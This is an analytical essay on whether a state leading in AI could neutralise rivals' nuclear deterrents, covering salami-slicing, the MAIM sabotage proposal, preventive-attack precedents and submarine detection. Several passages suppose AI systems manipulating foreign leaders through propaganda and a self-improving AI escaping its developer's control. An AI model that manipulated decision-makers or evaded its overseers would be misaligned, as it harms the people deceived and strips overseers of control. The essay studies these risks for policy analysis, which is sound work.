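A lagging state can respond to a cheaper attack by enlarging its arsenal. It can dig more silos and build more trucks and submarines without advanced AI, because the technology is old and well understood. The Soviet Union responded to American missile defence plans in this way. A lagging state could also make its missiles harder to stop, for example by making them burn faster, which gives interceptors less time to reach them. In the table above, defending against four faster-burning North Korean missiles takes twice as many satellites as defending against 34 Sarmats. Lair and colleagues believe that Russia and China could easily adopt effective countermeasures.

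Pimpale accepts that a build-up would work at first. But earlier arms races slowed because both sides found them ruinous, and he expects an AI lead to remove that symmetry. The leader's costs would keep falling while the rival's stayed the same, so every year the rival would get less protection for its money. He estimates that the leader would take two to five years to build what it needed once its AI lead was large enough.

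Whether the rival could use those years depends on what each side has to build. Large fields of interceptors are impossible to hide, so the rival would have warning. The rival would also have an early advantage, because it would be expanding production of weapons it already makes while the leader would be mass-producing new systems for the first time. The advantage would shift to the leader if AI proved good at manufacturing as well as design, and the rival might not find out until the factories were running.

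A rival with good AI of its own could cut its costs too. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that defences against a state with powerful AI would require comparably powerful AI. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter such a state. Anthropic sells AI to the American government and would benefit if others accepted this argument, but Pimpale reaches much the same conclusion through a different argument. He thinks the gap between the two states matters more than how capable either one's AI is.

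A rival that could not close the gap might try to negotiate. Pimpale expects the terms to be harsh, because the leader would bargain from the strength it expected to have later. If the leader could demand more by waiting three years, it would have no reason to sign now for less. He suggests that the rival might have to offer minerals, access to its markets or its claims to resources in space. The rival would also need assurance that the leader would keep its word after pulling further ahead. For example, he suggests that the leader could put recent missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the rival if the leader broke the agreement.

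### Outgrowing a rival that keeps its missiles

A country that leads in AI might reach this position without threatening anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explores whether a country could come to dominate the world economy while respecting every international norm.

Today, if two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. AI that could do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and those workers would produce more output. A larger economy would then grow faster. Forethought's simplest model is

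Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the same for every country. Take a leader that begins with 60 units of output and a rival that begins with 40, and choose k so that the leader's growth starts at 3.3 percent a year and the rival's at 2.2 percent. After 15 years they have 120 and 60. After 27 years they have 600 and 100, and after 29 years the leader has 1,800 and the rival about 113. The leader's share of their combined output has gone from 60 to 94 percent, with most of the change in the last few years. The model gives the leader infinite output in year 30, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth down.

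The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same comparison and asks whether AI will cause a second split between fast- and slow-growing economies, though it treats AI's future impact as uncertain.

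Copying is the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing all the others. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions without paying to develop them, which is how Japan and later China grew so quickly. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow everyone else only with a concerted effort to keep its technology at home. It would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, and much of what they sold would be built abroad anyway, since most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries.

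A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagreed, citing Kokotajlo's essay on soft takeoff. The commenter argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so they would not speed up a hundredfold just because the leader's progress did. This is convincing if the rival has to copy everything by hand. A rival that could rent or steal the leader's AI might copy much faster.

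Outgrowing a nuclear state economically also does not make it obedient. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated in war. The cost of competing with a richer opponent contributed to the Soviet collapse, which tens of thousands of warheads did not prevent. But the United States did not gain control over Moscow, and Russia kept most of the arsenal. The leader's economic growth could make a rival irrelevant abroad and perhaps unstable at home. To gain more, the leader would have to use its wealth to force concessions.

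### Small demands and deniable attacks

"Salami-slicing" means taking a large prize in pieces too small to fight over. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives an example in which the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. The United States uses AI to gradually build up overwhelming conventional forces around the island, while sophisticated propaganda persuades China's elite that a war over Taiwan would end in a humiliating defeat. It could also carry out automated attacks on Chinese industry and military research, each small enough to deny. These would slow China down and make the next demand harder to resist.

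The auction example from the previous section shows why this might work. In that example, the rival's rulers would accept a 30 percent risk of war to keep power, which they valued at 300 units. Suppose the leader splits this into 60 demands, each worth 5 units to the rival and 10 to itself. The rival will accept only a 0.5 percent risk of war over each demand, while the leader will accept 1 percent. The rival therefore gives way every time, and by the sixtieth demand it has lost all 300 units.

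But the risks add up. If each demand carried a half-percent chance of war, the chance of war during the series would be about 26 percent, which is close to the risk of demanding everything at once. At a tenth of a percent each, it would be about 6 percent. A rival that saw the pattern would also have good reason to treat the first demand as if it were the whole series. The leader therefore needs demands that carry almost no risk and a rival that does not notice where they lead. Amodei worries that a state could take over others in this way, using surveillance and propaganda without ever presenting "a clear moment" at which a nuclear response would be appropriate.

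Nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear attack. A decision to use nuclear weapons may depend on how secure a regime feels, on domestic politics or on a leader's sense of honour. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges that one leader might tolerate a great deal while another reacts violently to something minor. It replies that the state leading in AI would need systems that could predict or manipulate decision-makers. In discussing treaties, Pimpale raises the related possibility of training an AI on a leader's past behaviour to act as that leader would. But no leader's past behaviour shows how they would respond to being slowly disempowered by a superior AI, so such a model would be least reliable in the situation where it was most needed.

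Manipulation would also face resistance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects very persuasive AI to work well on someone without AI help, but much less well on someone whose own AI checks the arguments. The defender's AI would have the advantages of being trusted and of arguing for the truth. If so, gradual coercion would most endanger states that lack capable AI of their own or depend on a foreign one.

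### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore reaches different conclusions about different targets, assuming the United States leads in AI. It concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, which it could use to resist manipulation, automate its factories and develop new weapons. The United States would remain too unsure that a first strike would succeed to attempt one, which would give China time to strengthen its forces and make success even less certain.

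Russia's position is almost the reverse, with a huge and varied arsenal and almost no ability to compete in AI. Pimpale expects Russia's armed forces to avoid American and Chinese commercial models for security reasons and to rely on open-source models several years behind the best. If the American and Chinese economies grew explosively, Russia's oil and gas would lose their importance, and nuclear threats, which are a poor tool for everyday disputes, would be almost its only remaining influence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia could eventually collapse politically without losing a war, unless another country, such as China, supplied it with chips and advanced models.

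The smaller nuclear states look easiest to disempower. They have fewer warheads for a defence to stop and fewer kinds of launcher to destroy, and most depend more on others, as North Korea does on Chinese coal and food. Some might become vassals simply by falling too far behind. Warhead count is an imperfect guide, though, since a few fast-burning missiles could be more expensive to stop than many older ones. Alliances could also make a state harder to disempower. Pimpale notes that if China led in AI and attacked the United States, the NATO treaty would commit Britain and France to respond, so China might have to neutralize three arsenals at once.

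The conclusion about China depends on China staying close enough in AI to keep repairing its deterrent. If the lead over China were as large as the lead over Russia, that conclusion would not apply, and China would face Russia's problem with about a seventh as many warheads. Pimpale thinks a lagging state has far more influence over the outcome before the gap becomes that wide, because disrupting the leader's AI would achieve little once the new weapons were in place.

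## The view that an AI monopoly must be deterred before it exists

If a lagging state has most influence before the gap in AI grows wide, it also has a reason to stop the gap from growing. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, and that since every government can foresee this, none should expect to finish one undisturbed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They believe the great powers are already in it and that governments should work to make it more stable.

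### Why a rival's success and failure are both dangerous

The authors are most worried about an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a year would bring a decade's worth of advances. A small lead would then matter a great deal, because by the time a rival reached the same stage six months later, the leader would have made another five years of progress at the old pace.

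The developer might gain a strategic monopoly if it kept control of the resulting AI, but if it lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to loss of control, because current safeguards are unreliable and nobody could safely run repeated tests of the later stages. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even the developer's allies would have reason to object.

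Nuclear weapons offer some protection against a rival's superintelligence but not against an AI that nobody controls. If Fearon is right that AI could not defeat a second strike, a Chinese government with working missiles would have much less reason to risk war over an American superintelligence. An uncontrolled AI, however, has no cities to lose, so the threat of retaliation would not restrain it. Loss of control would also harm the developer, so a government that took the danger seriously might stop without any foreign threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt this, because they expect officials who fear losing a race to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

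### Espionage, sabotage and strikes on data centres

The three authors describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions that gives a rival state time to back down. The first step is espionage to learn what the rival is building. The second is covert sabotage of the work by insiders or hackers. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. The authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

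Hendrycks and Khoja also think the developer would struggle to protect itself. No defence can currently shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could interfere during construction. Any state able to reach the project could try to disable it, not only the closest competitor. They suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

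These incentives could start a war by mistake, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several ways to reduce that risk. Governments would tell each other which projects they found intolerable and how they might respond. They would stop chip smuggling to keep the most dangerous AI from extremists and reckless regimes. Developers would build their largest data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. In time, AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

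The least intuitive proposal is that states should agree not to bury or fortify their data centres. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. Fortifying a data centre would suggest that its owner meant to finish building a superintelligence whatever anyone else did. The standoff is meant to last only until states can agree on a safer way to develop the technology.

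### How MAIM differs from MAD

MAIM's name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work at different times.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | Building a superintelligence alone |
| Threatened response | Devastation of the attacker's country | Disabling the project |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
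| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Early warning, and sabotage that works |
| Cost of waiting | Low, if the weapons can survive | Possibly the last chance to act |

A government that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can afford to wait when a warning is ambiguous. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), waiting another month for better intelligence might give the rival time to finish building the AI that would secure its monopoly, so each side faces a deadline without knowing exactly when it falls.

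MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because rival states threaten to make the project fail. It becomes deterrence by punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as preemption and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and call an attack on a threat that is still growing "preventive". Most attacks on an unfinished AI project would be preventive.

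Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective and check whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has them. They find no clear red line, no reliable view of the rival's progress, no easy way to attribute hostile uses of AI and no shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether a state could still retaliate after an AI-enabled attack, whether sabotage would succeed and whether the developer could control its own AI.

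Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM does not need a surviving retaliatory force, because the sabotage would come before the monopoly exists. They say it does not need attribution either, because the prospect of losing a project can deter its owner whoever the saboteur is. The first answer is sound, but the second conflicts with their claim that small attacks warn the developer that it has crossed a line. A developer that cannot tell who attacked it, or mistakes sabotage for a software fault, will not receive the warning.

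Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes a more fundamental objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that peace between the superpowers rested on neither being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid and that MAD itself worked despite strained assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a separate idea, but it means the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

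### Could a rival see the project in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would be watching the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less than its American competitors. It surprised senior officials who had served under Biden and Trump, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years.

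A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Arnold thinks missing a breakthrough would look so disastrous that frightened governments would err towards attacking. Each government would also know that its rival was reasoning the same way, which would give both a motive to attack early. Research spread over many laboratories would be harder to follow. Better spying could make matters worse, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress could also help the spy's own country catch up.

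Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. Hendrycks edits the magazine that published both Arnold's critique and this reply. They argue that states would spy on each other and fear surprise even without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce the risk of error. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but it changes what a false alarm leads to. A government with no plan to attack data centres might respond to bad intelligence with a protest or by speeding up its own programme, while a government committed to MAIM would already have the sabotage prepared.

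Inspections would help, but states would first have to obtain them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the original proposal is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when the threat applies. They could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, though that would be much closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect mutual fear to make inspections attractive, since both governments might prefer them to an uncontrolled race. Fear led to some arms control in the Cold War, but only after years of dangerous competition, and AI may advance too quickly to leave that much time.

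Abecassis also argues that MAIM's main red line comes too late. By the time thousands of AI systems are designing their successors, the developer may be very close to a decisive strategic advantage. The developer also approaches that line gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research, so no single step looks like grounds for an attack. This resembles the salami-slicing described earlier, except that the developer may not intend to deceive anyone.

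Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold lies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States could identify the damage from a cyberattack before deciding how to respond, whereas a state following MAIM would have to act while the harm is still a forecast.

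The time needed depends on the whole chain of decisions. Suppose a recursion takes six months. If spies need two months to recognise it, officials need two more to agree on its meaning and saboteurs need one to act, the developer has only one month to respond to a warning before the attackers must escalate. If the recursion takes two years, the same delays leave 19 months, and gradual escalation becomes plausible.

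Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating computing power. States would have more time, but the world would have to give up or postpone many useful applications of AI. MAIM is meant to avoid this by separating dangerous projects from acceptable ones, but it is not clear that anyone can do so reliably when the same general-purpose models write commercial software and help with AI research.

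### Would the threat of sabotage be enough?

Even a well-timed attack may only delay a project. Developers watch training closely, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In two sets of war games he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly, and both AI programmes slowed but continued. If sabotage delays each side by six months, the leader is still as far ahead.

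Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND, writing with Mazarr, raised the further problem that a state loses its project whether it stops or continues and is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument in their reply.

Suppose a superintelligence is worth 100 to its developer and the project costs 10. If the only penalty is that sabotage may make the project fail, continuing is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 90 percent. If the prize is worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 99 percent. MAIM rests on the premise that the prize is enormous, which makes its main threat harder to rely on. Adding a punishment would lower the threshold. With a prize of 100 and further attacks that were certain to follow and do the developer another 30 in damage, sabotage would need to succeed only 60 percent of the time. But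 those further attacks are the ones most likely to start a war. Abecassis allows that governments are often more cautious than such calculations suggest, and that a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Its threats would be strongest against the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, so the developer might choose a slower one. Protecting the project would use money and effort that could have gone into research. A developer that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions, which would help other governments justify sterner action. Hendrycks and Khoja also think present-day AI is very exposed, because most laboratories have poor security and supply chains are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

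These benefits are real but fall short of the stalemate that the original strategy predicts. A rival worried about its second strike gains from delay only if it uses the time to catch up in AI or to make its weapons harder to destroy. Six months would help it steal a model or disperse some missile trucks, but that is too little time to build a submarine.

The rival may also not need to attack at all. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A rival that expects to keep up has little reason to start a conflict. The strategy's defenders reply that a recursion could turn those six months into a much larger gap in capability. The rival would then have to keep stealing models deep into the recursion and have enough chips to run them.

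### Nuclear deterrence also protects data centres

The leader in AI would usually be a nuclear-armed state, and the weapons that make a rival hesitate to invade would also make it hesitate to bomb a data centre. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might fear the risk of nuclear war more than the possibility of American domination.

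Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines can deter. They are probably right, but the threat deters attacks on the United States, including those MAIM depends on. Nuclear deterrence could therefore protect a state that leads in AI while it builds the means to escape its rivals' nuclear deterrence.

In the auction described earlier, the state that cares more about the outcome can accept a higher risk. That would favour China if it believed its regime was at stake and Washington was merely hoping for an advantage. But after strikes on its own territory, the American government would no longer regard the stakes as small. China's resolve would also depend on how sure it was of the danger. It would be less willing to fight over a 20 percent chance of subjugation in ten years than over an invasion already under way.

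Covert sabotage avoids some of this risk because it causes less visible damage, but it is less reliable. If it fails, the attacker must either give up or move to open attacks. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily bury them out of reach of conventional attack. If developers learn to spread training over many ordinary sites, Mazarr's objection becomes much stronger.

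### Three precedents for preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed after the Second World War attacking the Soviet Union before it could rival the United States. Some of his statements called for threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, which resembles MAIM's idea of using threats to obtain inspections. Washington did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

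In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together and received no encouragement. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

In Iran, the attacks did take place, and Stuxnet came to light in 2010. Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, so Israel and the United States eventually escalated to bombing nuclear sites in June 2025. When Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison three months later, they still described the American effort as ongoing.

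None of the three targets had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China even while their programmes were unfinished, and the only country attacked was much weaker than its attackers. These cases suggest that a strike on a nuclear-armed AI leader is unlikely, but they are few and the stakes were different. Washington still had far more nuclear weapons than Moscow in 1949 or Beijing in 1964, so neither test left it defenceless. A government that expected a superintelligence to remove its second-strike capability would have a stronger motive to attack than the United States had then.

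*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the second finding.

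That second result reverses the usual MAIM scenario, in which a frightened laggard attacks the leader. A state that already had AGI would know AGI's value and might have better means of sabotage, while its rival's project would still be vulnerable. The leader might then disable the laggard's data centres to stay ahead, in which case threats of sabotage would help to preserve the monopoly that MAIM is meant to prevent.

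Much depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND research that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, explaining the technology to governments could be dangerous, although keeping them ignorant hardly seems wise. This dilemma applies to MAIM, because its threats deter only governments that take superintelligence seriously.

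The argument that a race invites attack is older than MAIM. *The Manhattan Trap* pointed out in December 2024 that the usual reasons for racing also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, the losing side has a strong reason to interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that preventive war becomes more plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others. Such a promise is hard to make credible because a leader strong enough to break it would also be strong enough to ignore the consequences.

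### Exposed or protected data centres

Mazarr thinks states should do almost the opposite of what MAIM recommends. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse, conceal and defend their data centres, so that neither could expect to cripple the other with a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the American AI industry more resilient and draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mueller and Mazarr co-wrote an earlier critique of MAIM, so the two proposals come from much the same group.

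Both camps cite Cold War precedents. The argument for MAIM draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept cities exposed, while the RAND argument draws on the protection of retaliatory forces. The superpowers wanted both vulnerable cities and safe missiles. A data centre is like a city in that its owner could not accept losing it, but it could also produce the weapons for a first strike, so the analogy does not settle whether to protect it.

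The choice depends mainly on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. No single moment would then justify an attack, and a MAIM posture would only add what he and his colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If instead recursive self-improvement opened a large gap within months, well-protected data centres would let the leader finish without interruption. A promise not to attack would also look worst to the lagging state just when it mattered most.

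*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for AI companies to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but its deterrence regime, MAIM, depends on foreign governments being able to watch and sabotage AI projects. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. A company would have to keep out criminals while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, and it could not be sure that a stolen model would stay with the service that took it.

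### Does MAIM describe how the United States and China behave?

The authors say that MAIM is already the default, which is a stronger claim than saying that governments ought to adopt it. Delaney breaks the claim into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the United States leads:

- China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent).
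- Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15. Even at 39 percent, MAIM would be a serious possibility rather than the default.

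There is little public evidence for the claim so far. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, if states were already thinking this way, nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja replied, found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

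By autumn 2026, the conditions for MAIM were closer to being met. Rendall and colleagues say that the use of AI agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion. They quote President Trump as saying that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and everyone else. Such claims should have alarmed China if it accepted MAIM's premises, yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

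U.S. and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends talks of this kind because they could stop one side from misreading the other. But two governments would want such talks even if neither had thought of bombing a data centre. The Lima statement is a shared promise of restraint, which fits Mazarr's programme of reassurance at least as well as it fits MAIM. Evidence for MAIM would be, for example, one government telling the other that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, or offering inspections to avoid sabotage.

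Secret sabotage may already be happening, and the lack of news reports is only weak evidence against it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say, however, that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to attack is common knowledge. Officials could convey such a warning privately, but it would have to reach the people who decide how fast to build advanced AI. MAIM may still prove right about a later stage, when one state's lead is visibly growing. China's response would then depend partly on whether its leaders still trusted their submarines and mobile launchers to survive an attack.

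## Finding and destroying every nuclear weapon

The difficulty of a splendid first strike depends heavily on timing. In peacetime, as Pimpale points out, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and many of their submarines are in port. An attacker who struck without warning might have to search only for a handful of submarines at sea. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and more submarines would sail, so the attacker would have far more hidden targets to find. Pimpale expects preparations for a strike to take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and a single leak could prompt the victim to disperse its weapons.

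### Searching the ocean for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and radio waves almost completely, and light does not travel far through it. Sound does, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up a submarine's noise without revealing the hunter. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. However, the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

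In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) uses search theory and published measurements to analyze each stage of a submarine hunt. He concludes that American, Russian and Chinese submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for at least the next 20 years.

One reason is the time a search takes. A hunter can sweep a submarine's whole patrol area and still miss it, because the submarine may have moved into water that the hunter has already covered. If the submarine moves at random, the chance of having found it after time t is roughly

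P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time needed to sweep the area once. A 95 percent chance takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and a 99 percent chance takes 4.6 times as long.

An underwater drone that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away and travelled at 10 kilometres an hour would cover 100 square kilometres an hour. It would need more than 11 years to sweep 10 million square kilometres of ocean. A thousand drones could do it in about four days, though they would need 19 days for a 99 percent chance of finding any particular submarine. American submarines can use a larger area than this, and the assumed detection range may be too high. Stefanick cites a Chinese study's estimate that, in the Miyako Strait near Okinawa, a sonar array towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 kilometres.

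With 100,000 drones, a single sweep would take an hour. Covering the area therefore depends partly on money, and Pimpale expects AI to make such hardware cheaper. But more sensors also produce more false alarms. Stefanick explains that sonar software must classify signals as submarines or background noise thousands or millions of times an hour. If it classified a million signals an hour and mislabeled noise as a submarine once in 10,000 times, it would report about 100 false contacts an hour while searching for perhaps ten submarines. Less sensitive software would report fewer false contacts but miss more submarines.

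AI could improve this trade-off, but only up to a point. Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become dense enough. That threshold varies from system to system, and past it an AI leader would need better sensors, not just better software.

The hunter also has to keep tracking each submarine it finds while it looks for the others. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. A follower can work out the distance by manoeuvring, but only if it can move faster than the submarine without becoming noisy. Several drones could compare directions instead, but their messages might expose them. Most drones also lack the endurance to follow a submarine for weeks. Pimpale suggests powering them with small nuclear sources, which might take a year or more to develop.

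### Radar satellites, lidar and magnetic sensors

Satellites appeal to an attacker because they can search the whole ocean, even when the attacker has no idea where a submarine is. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, works at night and through cloud. It cannot detect a deep submarine directly, but it may pick up the faint pattern that the submarine's wake leaves on the surface. Missile submarines usually patrol slowly and at depth, and in Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, either condition dramatically reduced the chance of detection, as did strong wind.

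Lidar fires laser pulses into the water and measures the light that returns. Pimpale says it can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Stefanick calculates that a satellite passing overhead would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times, which would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Such a laser is feasible, but it would cover only a strip about 10 metres wide. On the same assumptions, a strip 10 kilometres wide would take 2 megawatts.

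Lidar cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Pimpale replies that the attacker can wait for a clear day. But if ten submarines were far apart and each had a 40 percent chance of clear sky above it, the sky would be clear above all ten at once only about one time in 10,000. The attacker could find them on different days, but would then have to follow each one until the attack. Neither lidar nor radar satellites can find a submarine under sea ice.

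Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull at about a kilometre. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim a range of 6 kilometres for quantum sensors, which would help a hunter that already knew roughly where to look. Pimpale also raises the possibility of detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can block. One existing neutrino detector uses 50,000 tons of water. A useful one would have to be much smaller, and he describes the physics that might allow this as speculative.

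In a talk on missile submarines (SSBNs), *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez made rough calculations for most of these sensors. He found that quantum sensors would not overcome the present obstacles and that satellites and lidar would need implausibly large advances. The exception was AI that processes passive sonar, though the published results pointed to gradual improvement. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) judges that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

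*Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, is more pessimistic about submarines and warns that countering future detection methods may prove impossible. It considers what future science might allow, while Sanchez judges what looks plausible from present technology. An AI leader might narrow the gap between present technology and future science by doing decades of research in a few years.

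### Decoys, protected waters and the Cold War precedent

American submarines rely on the size of the open ocean to stay hidden. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", seas near home that their ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can protect. An attacker knows roughly where to look but has to hunt in hostile waters. Stefanick treats this as two simultaneous searches, with the attacker hunting for a missile submarine while the defender hunts for the attacker. If the defender would find the attacker at three times the rate at which the attacker would find a missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of making the first detection. The defender can improve those odds by adding sensors, which are easier to install and maintain close to shore. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past friendly sensors, a tactic known in the Cold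 War as "delousing".

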